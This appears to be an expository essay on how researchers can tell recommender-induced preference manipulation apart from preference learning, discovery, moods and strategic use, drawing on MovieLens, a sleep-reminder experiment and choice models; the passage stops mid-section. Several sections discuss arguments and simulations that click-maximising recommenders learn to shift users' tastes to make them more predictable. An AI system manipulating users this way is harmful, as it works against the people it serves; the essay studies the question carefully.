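# Telling preference manipulation apart from preference learning and discovery in recommender users

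## What it means to say a recommender changed someone's preferences

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that picks a few items for each user from a stock too large to look through, and learns from how the user responds. Recommenders fill social network feeds and suggest the next video on YouTube, songs on Spotify and films on Netflix. Critics suspect that recommenders change what people want, and some say they do so in whatever direction makes people easier to satisfy. But tastes also change as people come across new things, find out what they like and get older. Anyone who wants to test the critics' claims has to tell these kinds of change apart, usually from records that show only what a person clicked on.

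### The loop

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes the interaction between a recommender and a user as a loop. The recommender shows a set of items, called a slate, and the user picks one. The system records the pick and uses a rule called the policy to turn the whole history of slates and picks into the next slate. The recorded responses, such as clicks, watch time, likes and shares, are usually called engagement, and platforms generally tune the policy to increase it.

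In the model of Carroll and colleagues, both the record and the user's internal state change on each pass. The internal state includes the user's preferences and changes partly in response to the slate. The recommender cannot observe this state directly. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the paper, said in a podcast interview with the World Economic Forum that to the algorithm a person is simply a click history, perhaps the last hundred or thousand interactions.

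Economists have noticed that consumption feeds back into both the recommender and the consumer's beliefs. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) describe how recommendations affect what people consume, and how the record of that consumption then trains the system that makes the next recommendations. The effect on the consumer's beliefs is less familiar. Someone who watches one Korean thriller learns something about Korean thrillers in general, feels surer about the next one, and so becomes more likely to watch it. A log of plays or clicks records the joint result of both processes without separating them.

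### Choices, beliefs and preferences

Researchers in this area mostly use "preference" to mean how much a user values items. Carroll and colleagues represent a user's preferences at time *t* as a list of numbers, *u*, and each item as another list, *x*. The item's value to the user is the product *u·x*. Researchers can't observe *u*, so they infer it from the user's choices, which is risky because choices depend on more than preferences.

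*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) repeats an example in which a woman called Sam eats a full spoon of wasabi paste because she thinks it is avocado cream. An observer who concluded that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would predict her later food choices poorly, because her choice came from both a preference and a false belief.

In Aridor and colleagues' framework, each film has a match value for each viewer, which is how good it would be for that viewer. Before watching, the viewer does not know this value but holds a belief about it, made up of a best guess and a degree of uncertainty. The viewer also has a consideration set, the films that come to mind as options. A recommendation can add a film to the consideration set or shift the viewer's belief about it, and either change may lead the viewer to watch something they would otherwise have missed. Since neither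 requires the match value to change, a recommender can have a large effect on choices while leaving preferences unchanged.

Some economists would reject the distinction because they hold that a preference is just a pattern in choice behaviour, a view Beck criticises. On this view, saying that someone prefers tea to coffee means that they would choose tea in some circumstances where coffee is available. Beck sets out two standard objections. One is the problem about belief that Sam illustrates. The other is that a choice cannot cause itself, so preferences can explain choices only if the two are different things. The second objection is important here because the charge against recommenders is that they alter what people want, which causes people to click more. Even someone who holds the behavioural view cannot infer a change of preference from a log alone, because the view concerns what a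 person would choose from given options, and a recommender changes the options every time it shows a new slate.

In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that research on recommenders has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate, and that it relies on economic theories that later work in philosophy and the behavioural sciences has overturned. A claim that a recommender "changed users' preferences" may therefore mean little more than that their clicks changed, so readers should check whether it refers to preferences or only to clicks.

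### Russell's argument

The best-known version of the claim that recommenders change users' preferences comes from Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a discussion thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the central passage. Designers typically build content-selection algorithms to maximise the probability that users click. Russell argues that the best way to do this is to change what people like, rather than show them what they already like: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." The system can then reliably supply them with things to click on. Russell adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and draws large political conclusions from this.

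The strongest form of the argument assumes that the system is rewarded for clicks over a long period, that some users are easier to get clicks from than others, that what users see changes how easy they are to get clicks from, and that the learning method is good enough to find sequences of items that exploit this. Nobody at the company has to intend the result, and the software doesn't need a concept of a mind. Russell told the World Economic Forum that the polarisation was probably a by-product, and that the algorithm does not know human beings exist.

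An invented example shows why the long period matters. Suppose a user clicks on half of the slates a recommender usually shows. The user would click on only three in ten slates of some unfamiliar material at first, but after twenty of them would become an enthusiast who clicks on nine in ten. Over 100 slates, leaving the user's tastes alone yields 50 clicks. Showing the unfamiliar material yields 6 clicks from the first twenty slates and 72 from the remaining eighty, for a total of 78, and breaks even at 30 slates. A recommender that maximizes only the next click would never show the unfamiliar material, because the user is less likely to click on it at first. Carroll and colleagues report that training for long-term engagement is a growing trend, usually by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. They mention YouTube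 and Meta among the companies leading such work. They also give reasons why some tastes bring more engagement than others: there may be more content to serve them, or they may simply be stronger.

### An incentive is not yet an effect

The argument so far covers what a recommender would gain by changing people, which doesn't establish that any recommender has changed anyone. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the system's score, revealed if the learning method would pick the behaviour up given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the system actually behaves that way. If a recommender's training never accounts for the later consequences of its slates, a strong incentive may be present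 but not revealed. If training does account for them, the recommender may still not pursue the incentive, because the pattern is too hard to learn or because another way of winning clicks works better. Even a recommender that pursues the incentive may fail, because people may not change in the way the argument requires.

Krueger and colleagues also point out that a system can make its user base more predictable without changing anyone's preferences. If inflammatory stories drive moderate readers away, the readers who stay are easier to predict.

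*Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a forum thread, grants that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell describes and change people so that they become more predictable, but questions whether present systems do. Changing people in this way seems hard, and any gain from it would probably be swamped by noise and by the much larger, easier gain from showing people what they already like. A later exchange in the thread suggests that training would probably still settle on a feed full of extreme political content even if such content did not make anyone more predictable, because it wins clicks immediately. If so, an extreme feed alone is not evidence that Russell's mechanism is at work.

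I would not read this as clearing the recommender, however. 

A feed trained only to get immediate clicks could still change its readers. Carroll and colleagues note that short-sighted recommenders can also influence users in systematically undesirable ways. So an incentive to influence users isn't necessary for an effect on them, nor is it enough to establish one.

Russell's statements about the evidence vary in strength. In the interview he said "we actually don't know" whether AI drives polarisation, because the companies keep the data to themselves, and what outsiders could analyse was suggestive but not conclusive. Russell (2023), in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, told a US Senate subcommittee that "theoretical analysis and simulations" suggest recommenders learn to manipulate users, and that the companies' secrecy made large-scale experiments on the question impossible. For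 the first claim he cites the paper by Carroll and colleagues, which says nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice and acknowledges that its simulation was set up so that a reinforcement learning system would act on its incentive. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) also reports that a standard learning algorithm came to shift the tastes of simulated users. These results show that the mechanism can work when users behave as the programmers specified, but not whether real users behave that way.

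### One log, seven explanations

An invented case will help from here on. A listener uses a music streaming service with a recommender. In the first month jazz makes up 10% of the listener's plays, and six months later it makes up 40%. Jazz is a convenient choice because hardly anyone objects to it, so there is less temptation to decide that something went wrong merely from where the listener ended up. At least seven explanations fit the log:

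- The recommender learned a taste that was there all along, and the slates took six months to catch up with it.
- The listener learned which items exist, having always liked this sort of music without knowing the names of the people who play it.
- The listener discovered a liking by trying jazz properly for the first time and finding that it suited them.
- Repetition made the listener fond of jazz, so that a tune which meant nothing on first hearing was welcome by the twentieth.
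- The listener matured, and would have drifted towards jazz at this stage of life with any feed or none.
- The listener gamed the feed by playing jazz on purpose to get different recommendations, a habit that the survey in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) asks users about directly.
- The recommender manipulated the listener, steering them towards jazz by a route that wronged them, for instance because it was hidden or played on a weakness.

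More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Of the thirty percentage points, ten might come from better matching, ten from a real discovery and ten from repetition, and the log would look the same under any other split.

### Three questions

The first question is whether the listener's taste changed at all. What they play can change while their taste stays the same, if the recommender has only caught up with an old taste, or if the listener has heard of new artists or is playing jazz only to steer the feed. Discovery is harder to classify, because finding out what one has liked all along can produce the same behaviour as coming to like something new, and people disagree about whether the two always differ.

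Even if the taste did change, the recommender may not have caused it. Maturation is a genuine preference shift, meaning a change over time in what a person values, but the recommender has no part in it. How much of a shift the recommender caused depends on what it is compared with. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) measures influence as the distance between a person's expected preferences under the policy in use and under a reference policy. Suppose a trustworthy measure put the listener's liking for jazz at 10 before and 40 after, and that with a different feed it would have reached 30. The whole shift is 30 points, and the induced shift, the part that would not have happened under the comparison policy, is 10. A different comparison would give a different number, and *Constructive Alignment* accepts that the appropriate comparison depends on cultural and developmental context.

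Whether the change was wrongful is a third question, which answering the second does not settle. Ashton and Franklin (2022) describe a case in which a recommender causes a shift that the user welcomes. They argue that no causal analysis can tell this case from an unwelcome or manipulative one, because doing so requires knowing what the user thinks of their own preferences. Krueger and colleagues make the related point that designers should not want to prevent changes that good arguments or evidence bring about. Accounts of manipulation differ over what makes influence wrongful, so two people could agree on every measurement of the jazz listener and still disagree about whether the listener was wronged. A feed that plants a false belief may also wrong a user whose tastes never change, but the complaint is then about deception, and evidence of changed preferences would be irrelevant.

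## Choosing what to measure and ruling out false signs of change

The jazz listener's log records what they played, but to find out whether their taste changed, a researcher needs a measure of taste on at least two dates. Possible measures include behaviour such as clicks and watch time, ratings, survey answers, instructions that users type into the app, and values that a statistical model infers from choices. Any of these can change while taste stays the same.

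### Behaviour, ratings and statements

Clicks and watch time are the easiest measures to get because platforms log them for every user. Rakova and Chowdhury (2019), in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, note that recommenders treat these records as ratings, so stopping a video partway counts as a low rating and replaying a song as a high one. But watch time alone can't reliably show why someone finished a video. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, gives three possible reasons: the viewer may enjoy it, be frightened by it or want to check whether it is true.

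A rating is at least a deliberate judgement, but users may rate the same item differently at different times. Rakova and Chowdhury also mention anchoring, in which a number someone has already seen influences the number they give next. If a site displays a predicted rating of four stars, users may give ratings closer to four, which makes the recommender look more accurate than it is. This matters for Russell's argument that recommenders make people more predictable, because anchoring would make users look more predictable even if their preferences had not changed. A researcher who plans to compare ratings six months apart should first ask some users to rate the same items twice within a few days. If the ratings differ no more over six months than over those few days, the difference is not evidence that preferences shifted.

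Surveys let researchers ask about things that logs don't record, such as whether a listener enjoyed a song or simply left it on. Researchers can also ask everyone the same questions, regardless of what each person's feed has shown. But people misremember, some try to guess what the researcher wants to hear, and those who reply may differ from those who don't. People also can't report how much they like music they have never heard, partly because they lack information about it and haven't yet discovered their own tastes.

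Economists call preferences that they infer from choices "revealed" and preferences that people report "stated". Collecting both and looking at where they differ is more useful than treating one as the truth and the other as a distortion of it. If the listener's plays go from 10% jazz to 40% while their answers to the same survey questions stay the same, the slates are the first thing to check. If the answers change and the plays don't, the recommender may not have caught up, or the listener may be describing the taste they would like to have.

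### When an instruction and later behaviour conflict

Until recently, users had few ways to tell a recommender in their own words what they wanted. In October 2026, Meta extended a feature called Your Algorithm from Instagram to Facebook. Users can now describe what they want more or less of, the system may ask follow-up questions, and recommendations change within the same session (Sunil, 2026, *Meta launches 'Your Algorithm' on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*). Meta's researchers therefore have a new, dated record of stated preferences alongside the old record of behaviour.

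A user's instructions and watch time will sometimes disagree. Trattner describes someone who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness because a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring and the person moves on, but the feed keeps showing content about the illness. If this person then typed that they wanted no more videos about it, but watched one to the end three days later, their watch time would suggest they were still interested, despite the instruction.

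Meta combines typed instructions with its existing signals, according to Trattner, so an instruction does not simply override what the user does next. The older "Not interested" button works similarly. Meta's *User Control* page describes it as feedback that the recommendation systems take into account. If the system gives enough weight to that one finished video, the topic comes back, and the user sees more of it and probably watches some. In the log, this would look like an interest that faded and revived, though the revival might be due entirely to how the system weighed the two signals.

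Instructions are also imperfect measures of taste, because some express only a passing want. On Threads, another Meta app, a typed request lasts three days, and PPC Land's *meta lets threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* gives the example of asking for more posts during live basketball games. The wording may also leave the scope unclear. Someone who asks for fewer disaster videos may still want the local newspaper's coverage of a flood.

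Researchers testing for preference change should record the date, wording and intended duration of each instruction a user gives. They can then count the videos on that topic that the feed served afterwards and calculate the fraction the user watched. Trattner proposes related checks on the controls themselves, such as whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed date. A user who watches one illness video out of two hundred served has hardly contradicted the instruction. Searching for such videos is much stronger evidence of continuing interest, though still not of enjoyment.

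### Inferring preferences with a choice model

A choice model lets researchers take account of what was on offer. The standard one is the conditional logit, in which the probability of choosing an item is proportional to exp(β·*x*·*u*). As before, *x·u* is the value of item *x* to a user with preferences *u*. For an item *x* on a slate *S*:

*P*(choose *x* from *S*) = exp(β·*x*·*u*) / Σ exp(β·*y*·*u*), where the sum runs over every item *y* on the slate.

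The number β sets how closely choices follow values. At β = 0, the user picks at random. When β is large, the user almost always picks the highest-valued item.

The formula shows why raw shares of plays mislead. A listener who values all ten tracks on a slate equally picks each one with probability one in ten. If the recommender goes from offering one jazz track per slate to offering four, jazz rises from 10% of plays to 40%, as in the jazz listener's log, even though *u* has not changed. To correct for this, a researcher needs the slates as well as the plays.

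Even with the slates, something stays hidden. When the slate holds two items, the probability of choosing the better one depends only on β multiplied by the gap between their values:

- With a gap of 1 and β = 2, the product is 2 and the favoured item wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or 88%.
- With a gap of 2 and β = 1, the product is again 2 and the probability is again 88%.

The first user has a mild preference and acts on it consistently, while the second has a preference twice as strong but acts on it more erratically. We can't distinguish them by observing more choices, because β and *u* enter the formula only as a product. Showing the same pair a thousand times only estimates the 88% more precisely, and larger slates don't help either.

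Economists usually handle this by fixing β at 1 and measuring everything else relative to it. This is harmless in a single snapshot, but in a comparison over time it assumes that the user's consistency never changed, which is a bad assumption to leave unstated here. If a listener used to choose jazz over pop 60% of the time and now does so 88% of the time, they may have come to like jazz more. Or their choices may have become more consistent because a flatmate stopped using the account, or because they stopped leaving the app playing when no one was listening. Russell specifically claims that users become more predictable, and choices alone can't distinguish that from a taste growing stronger.

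Some patterns of choice help distinguish a change in taste from a rise in β. A rise in β multiplies every gap between items by the same factor, so it can't turn the less favoured of two items into the favourite. If the listener used to choose jazz over pop 30% of the time and now does so 70% of the time from comparable slates, greater consistency can't be the explanation. Researchers can also test how long an advertisement the listener will sit through to hear jazz when pop plays without one. If the listener initially picks jazz half the time with a thirty-second advertisement, a rise in β alone leaves that break-even point at thirty seconds, whereas a stronger taste for jazz relative to pop raises it. This test replaces one assumption with another, that the listener's dislike of advertisements has stayed the same, but the new assumption is easier to check.

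### Changes in the recommender and the catalogue

A recommender starts with a poor estimate of a new user's preferences. As the estimate improves, the slates change, which changes what the user plays. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) models a system that observes each user's type with random error and chooses content only to match users' preferences. When the error is symmetric between majority and minority tastes, the share of users who are served minority content is at most the share who prefer it, and usually smaller, because in doubtful cases the majority taste is more likely to be right.

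An example using Haupt's model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose one listener in ten prefers jazz, the rest prefer pop, and the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation half the distance between the two types. The best possible system then gives jazz to about 6% of listeners. If that standard deviation is halved, the figure rises to nearly 10%. Jazz listening across the service would grow by more than half only because the recommender became more accurate, while every listener's taste stayed the same.

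Platforms also rebuild their systems. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* page, updated in June 2026, describes the ranking models and their input signals as changing frequently. A break in a user's log that coincides with a new model or control needs a different explanation from one that doesn't. The catalogue changes too. If the streaming service buys the rights to a large jazz label in the third month, jazz plays will rise among people who already wanted those records. One remedy is to compare choices only among items that were available in both periods and appeared on similar slates, but this discards much of the data.

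### The sleep-reminder experiment

Learning by the recommender can look like a lasting change in users, as Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) found in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign encouraging people to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. The platform raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen tenth of its users. It stopped for each user once one clip had appeared in their feed. A typical feed on the platform contains about 400 videos a day, so the change was tiny.

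Luo and colleagues followed 100,000 users from the treated group and 100,000 from the control group. During the campaign, the treated users spent 14.75% more time on the app in the small hours than the control group, and 2.18% more time overall. After the clips stopped, total use stayed roughly 1% higher for six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users less celebrity-related material than they would have liked. Because it rarely showed such material, it collected little evidence that they liked it, and so kept showing them little of it. The clips produced a burst of new responses, and the system adjusted the feed to match. Luo and colleagues call this "preference discovery", but it was the recommender that made the discovery, and the users' tastes may have been the same throughout. Someone with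 only the usage figures might instead conclude that the celebrities had given people a taste for late-night viewing.

To separate this from persuasion, Luo and colleagues treated the number of videos played in each category as the number recommended multiplied by the conversion rate, which is the fraction of recommended videos that users play. They measured how close 38 categories were to celebrity entertainment by how often each had appeared alongside it in users' feeds before the experiment. Recommendations grew most in the closest categories, and this relation was strong. Conversion rates rose in almost every category, but with no significant relation to closeness (*p* = 0.23). If the clips had worked as advertisements for celebrity content, conversion rates should have risen most in the closest categories. Time spent on live streams, which the short-video ranking does not control, did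 not change either, which counts against the idea that the clips made people like the platform more in general.

The argument is good but leaves a gap. A recommender learns from new tastes just as it does from old ones it had missed. If the clips had made some viewers fonder of celebrities, the system would also have recommended more celebrity videos, so the growth in recommendations fits both explanations. The argument therefore depends on the conversion rates, and a missing correlation across 38 categories is weak evidence of no effect. Conversion rates could also stay level because the system kept adding celebrity videos until the extra ones were no better received than other videos.

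Luo and colleagues also report that the celebrity share of the feed grew most among users who had been getting a moderate amount of such content, where the system had most to learn. This is weak evidence, because the differences between those groups and the others are only about one and a half times their standard errors. They also say they cannot fully exclude an advertising effect.

Still, because people were assigned at random, we can be sure that the campaign altered their feeds for weeks after it ended. A change that outlasts its trigger is therefore poor evidence of a change in taste, unless the researcher also knows what the feed showed in the meantime.

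### Passing moods

Checking whether a change in behavior persists is the obvious way to tell a mood from a change in taste, but it is less reliable when a recommender influences that behavior. Someone who plays only slow piano music in the week of a funeral has probably not changed their taste in music, and without a recommender, their listening a month later should show this. But a recommender may treat that week as evidence of a lasting taste and keep serving piano music. The listener may then keep playing some of it, so the mood still affects the data a month later. Trattner's example of the illness videos has the same structure.

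Moods can also distort the first measurement. If it falls in an unusual week, an ordinary return to normal looks like a change in preference. Taking several measurements before and after, spread over different days and hours, protects against this better than taking one of each. A survey described below found that some people keep separate accounts for different moods. This makes each account's log more consistent, but someone who opens a second account for jazz will seem, from the first account's log, to have lost interest in it.

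### Users who train their feeds

Recommenders generally treat a click as a response to the item alone, but some users, knowing that their clicks are recorded, choose what to click partly to influence later recommendations. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, documented this behaviour in a large online survey and modelled it as a signalling game, in which what users consume during an early phase affects what the system recommends afterwards. Such users may exaggerate whatever sets them apart. A jazz lover who also enjoys chart pop might skip the pop to avoid being grouped with the pop audience. The log would then understate how much the listener likes pop, and increasingly so as the listener got better at steering the recommendations.

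Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested for this by experiment. They built a music player and recruited 750 people, 657 of whom remained after exclusions for technical faults, inattention and extreme values. Each participant listened for two five-minute sessions. The songs came at random from a fixed pool, so nothing a participant did could affect what played next. Only the instructions varied:

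- Half the participants believed that the system would use their behaviour to recommend music to them at the end. The others believed that the study was about the tastes of the general population.
- Before the second session, some heard that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, some heard that it would pay more attention to listening time, and some heard nothing about how it worked.

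Participants' behavior depended a good deal on what they believed about the recommender, which it shouldn't have if they were simply reacting to songs. Those who thought likes and dislikes counted most used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those who thought listening time counted most. Participants who expected recommendations also behaved differently from those who didn't, on almost every measure. Cen and colleagues argue that a wish to please the experimenters can't be the main reason. In the survey that followed, nearly half the participants said they adjust their behavior in this way on real platforms, and some described ignoring content they like to avoid being flooded with it.

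The figure of 1.9 counts likes and dislikes together, so it shows that people expressed more opinions, not that they enjoyed the songs more. The experiment also gave participants a theory of the algorithm just before measuring them, whereas real users must work one out for themselves. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) argues that strategic behaviour by users is likely to be fairly limited because most people won't put in the effort, but it offers this only as an expectation. Cen and colleagues have data, though only from ten minutes in a laboratory and from what people say about themselves. How much strategic behaviour distorts the logs of a working platform is still unknown.

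Users who behave strategically can benefit the platform as well as themselves. In an example from *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023), a user avoids clicking on the occasional comedy video they would enjoy, because the system would infer the wrong preferences from the click. This improves the feed and leaves both the user and the platform better off, but it makes the log a less accurate record of what the user likes.

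Users may also click less to protect their own views. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who cut their probability of clicking by a fixed factor each time they notice that their opinion has moved too far from where it started. If the probability starts at 80% and halves each time, it falls to 10% after three such moments. A researcher who saw this drop might infer that the user had lost interest in the subject, when the user was resisting the feed's influence. The work is theory and simulation, so it doesn't show how many people behave this way.

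Strategic behaviour depends on what users believe about the system, so a researcher can look for it by asking them, or by comparing their behaviour when they think the system is recording with their behaviour when they think it isn't. Some of Cen and colleagues' participants said they use a browser's private mode for things they don't want the recommender to learn from. If a listener plays jazz only when they think the system is recording, they may be doing it more to shape their feed than because they like jazz.

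### Barrier-to-Exit: a measure from the log alone

Outside researchers rarely have access to slates, surveys or private sessions. Rakova and Chowdhury proposed a measure called Barrier-to-Exit that needs only a history of ratings. It is meant to approximate how much effort a user must make before the system registers a change in their preference. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) applied it to book ratings on Amazon.

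The calculation begins with a score for each user, each category of book and each period. For thrillers, say, take every book the user rated in the period, multiply its rating *r* by a number *m* between 0 and 1 for how well the book fits the category, and add up the results:

*c* = Σ *m*·*r*

Rystrøm then sets two thresholds, at two standard deviations above and below the user's average score over a moving time window. A user's preference counts as changed when their score goes from above the upper threshold to below the lower one. Barrier-to-Exit is the sum of the scores between the two thresholds during that change. For example, if the thresholds were 12 and 3, and a user's thriller scores were 14, 9, 7, 6 and 2, the barrier would be 9 + 7 + 6 = 22.

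Rystrøm had about 51 million ratings from some 15 million users between 1998 and 2018. Barrier-to-Exit was defined for about 51,000 of those users. Rystrøm found that it grew by 1.8% a year, or about 43% compounded over twenty years, after adjusting for how many ratings each user had made and for differences between users and between categories. The trend was highly significant and remained when Rystrøm removed some problematic categories.

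Those 51,000 people are unusually active reviewers, because Rystrøm dropped everyone with twenty ratings or fewer, and then everyone whose scores never made the full crossing. Rystrøm puts the remainder at roughly 0.1% of users, although the paper's totals imply something nearer 0.3%. The definition of a barrier also excludes the people who leave a category fastest. A user whose score drops from 14 to 2 in one step has no scores in between, and so has no barrier. If Amazon had made it effortless for many readers to change direction, those readers would be missing from the results.

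The score combines how much someone likes a genre with how much of it they read. Five thrillers at two stars each add up to 10, and so do two thrillers at five stars. The score will therefore show a change in preference when someone reads fewer thrillers because they have a new baby, but may not show one when someone reads as many as before and enjoys them less. Rystrøm adds that Amazon's recommender probably learns mainly from browsing and purchases rather than from ratings, which people post largely to help other shoppers. There are also few observations from the early years, so a handful of early reviewers strongly influence the estimated trend.

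For these reasons Rystrøm concludes that the study provides no "smoking gun" for manipulation. That seems right, and sampling is not the only problem. Barrier-to-Exit was designed to measure how slowly a system registers a change that has already happened in the user. A rising value could mean that readers' tastes change as freely as ever but the recommender is slow to follow, or that the recommender is keeping their tastes from changing. A growing catalogue or new reviewing habits could also raise the value without any influence from the recommender. Telling these explanations apart would require a record of what Amazon recommended to each reader, which only Amazon has.

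## Separating changed tastes from new information and self-discovery

Suppose the jazz listener wasn't trying to steer the feed and chooses jazz more often than before, even from comparable slates. They may have learned about particular records, discovered that they like jazz, or grown fond of it through repetition. Only the last is clearly a change in taste. Researchers can test for these mechanisms because they differ in whom they affect most and how long the effect lasts.

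### News about items

A recommendation can bring an item to mind and also suggest that it is good. Aridor and colleagues separated these effects in a field experiment on MovieLens, a free, non-commercial website that recommends films. Users watch the films elsewhere and come back to rate them. The home page opens with a row of eight "top picks", each with a poster and the rating that the system predicts the user will give.

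The experiment ran from late March to the end of October 2021, and the main analysis covers 1,006 users. For each user, Aridor and colleagues took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and divided them into trios of neighbours, so that the top three films formed one trio, the next three another, and so on. They then assigned the films in each trio at random:

- One film could appear both among the top picks and in surveys.
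- One film could appear in surveys but never among the top picks.
- One film appeared in neither.

Recommenders pick films that people are likely to want anyway, so comparing recommended films with all others would exaggerate the effect of recommending them. Each comparison here is therefore between films that the system predicted the same person would like about equally.

When users returned to the site, a survey asked them about ten films, showing only each film's title and poster. For films they had not seen, they predicted their rating and said how sure they were. A survey question brings a film to mind without recommending it, so the survey-only films measure the effect of exposure alone. The difference between them and the recommended films measures what a recommendation adds.

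Among trios in which at least one film had come up in a survey or a recommendation, users watched 1.2% of the films that appeared in neither. Exposure added 0.2 percentage points, and assignment to the recommendation group added another 1.8, for a total of 3.2%. These figures count a film as watched only if the user had earlier marked it as unseen or gave a viewing date. If any new rating counts as a viewing, exposure adds 1.1 points and recommendation another 1.3. The strict measure is probably better, because a survey question may prompt someone to rate a film they saw years ago. But the choice matters, since exposure accounts for a tenth of the combined effect on the strict measure and nearly half on the looser one.

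Users' beliefs predicted what they watched. Users were about one percentage point more likely to watch something for each extra star of expected rating, and two to three points less likely when they were completely uncertain rather than completely certain.

The evidence that recommendations changed those beliefs is weaker. On average, they had no detectable effect on how sure users were, or on how far users' expected ratings were from the site's predictions. They had a small effect when users had been very unsure. For a user with the maximum uncertainty of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the estimates imply that uncertainty fell by about 0.02 and that the expected rating moved about 0.06 stars closer to the prediction. Aridor and colleagues point out that this test probably understates the effect. Users who were persuaded by a recommendation to watch a film could no longer say what they expected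 of it, so the most persuasive recommendations dropped out of the data.

Recommendations also led people to look films up. Users later opened the details page for 1.2% of the survey-only films, and the rate was 4.5 percentage points higher for recommended films. This supports the idea that recommendations work partly by informing people. However, users could click through to the details page from the top picks but not from the survey. A recommended film could also stay on the home page for several visits. Some of the 1.8 points may therefore come from prominence or repetition, which the experiment did not separate from information.

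These results could occur without any change in people's taste in films. If a music service found the same pattern for jazz, it could be explained by listeners being better informed. The effect could also spread beyond the recommended records, because users in the experiment were surer about films that resembled ones they had already watched. Aridor and colleagues found no such pattern for films that resembled ones the site had merely recommended.

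Few platforms ask users about things they haven't tried. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this continuously. From March 2023 to May 2024, MovieLens used a row on its home page to ask users what they expected of particular films. The published data include their answers and a log of the site's recommendations. With such data, researchers can distinguish users who avoid a genre because they are unsure about it from users who know they dislike it. Ratings alone can't show this difference, because neither group rates the films. Many users ignored the questions, so the dataset also records unanswered prompts, which lets researchers check how users who answered differ from those who didn't.

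### A test from advertising research

Economists have long wanted to know whether advertisements inform people or persuade them in some other way. Ackerberg (2001), in *Empirically Distinguishing Informative and Prestige Effects of Advertising*, proposed a test. An advertisement that only informs should mainly affect people who have never tried the product, because the others already know what it is like. An advertisement that gives the product prestige should affect both groups. Ackerberg studied purchases of a new brand of yogurt and found that the advertisements mainly affected people who had never tried it. Ackerberg (2003), in *Advertising, learning, and consumer choice in experience good markets*, modelled how shoppers learn, allowed for both kinds of effect, and again found that advertising mostly informed them.

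The MovieLens experiment fits this pattern. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), a revised analysis of the experiment, finds that information has a stronger influence than exposure, particularly among less experienced users.

Information can also put people off. Anand and Shachar (2011) studied television show advertisements in *Advertising, the matchmaker* and note that an informative one can make a viewer less likely to watch, presumably because it reveals that the show is not for them. If recommending a record makes some listeners less likely to play it, information is a more natural explanation than persuasion.

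The test is harder to apply to film recommenders than to yogurt purchases, because shoppers buy the same yogurt many times but most people watch a film once. Researchers therefore have to define experience by genre, director or series. But someone who knows American jazz well can still learn something from a recommendation of Ethiopian jazz. Songs are easier because people replay them. A service could recommend a track to people who have already played it twenty times and see whether they play it more. Even then, the recommendation may only have reminded them of it. Adding a third group that sees the track's name in a survey, as in the MovieLens experiment, would let researchers measure the effect of a reminder alone.

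Researchers may also want to know whether experienced users enjoy the track more than they used to. Researchers who ask for ratings should hide the system's predictions to avoid anchoring. Simple lists of recommended items seem to be less of a problem, since *Effects of Personalized and Aggregate Top-N Recommendation Lists on User Preference Ratings* (2021) found no discernible bias from them in three laboratory experiments.

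### Finding out what one likes

A listener can read everything about a jazz record and still not know whether they enjoy jazz. Learning one's tastes through experience is hard to study because researchers don't know a person's true tastes either, and some people doubt that true tastes exist. In *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) got around this problem by assigning tastes to people. They gave each participant in an online experiment an "induced utility function", which set how much each good was worth to that participant. They could then see how far the participant's choices fell short of the best ones. Because the assigned values are fixed, such an experiment can show how people learn their tastes, but not whether experience changes them.

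The same economists work out the reasoning in *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (2025). People leave many things untried because trying something new means giving up something they already like. They are less likely to learn about goods that are rare, expensive or unpromising at first, and impatient or risk-averse people learn less in general. Their choices reverse as they learn and eventually settle, though not always on what they would like best.

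Delaney and colleagues also expect people to grow more pessimistic about things they haven't tried. Someone who overrates jazz tries it and discovers the mistake, but someone who underrates jazz doesn't try it and so stays mistaken. A recommender that gets this second person to try jazz may cause a large, sudden change in their listening just by correcting an old error. Early reversals are also to be expected when people are finding out what they like, and a stable listening history doesn't prove that someone has finished finding out.

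### How a platform can mislead people about their own tastes

Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, model a consumer whose tastes never change but who has to work out what they are. The consumer's tastes are a list of numbers, β, with one number for the value of each good. A bundle *x*, such as a playlist, gives the consumer enjoyment

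*u* = α + *x*·β + ε

where α is a known baseline and ε is random noise. The consumer estimates β by ordinary least squares regression, choosing the values that best fit all their past experiences. After each new bundle, they compare their enjoyment with what they expected and adjust their estimates to account for the surprise.

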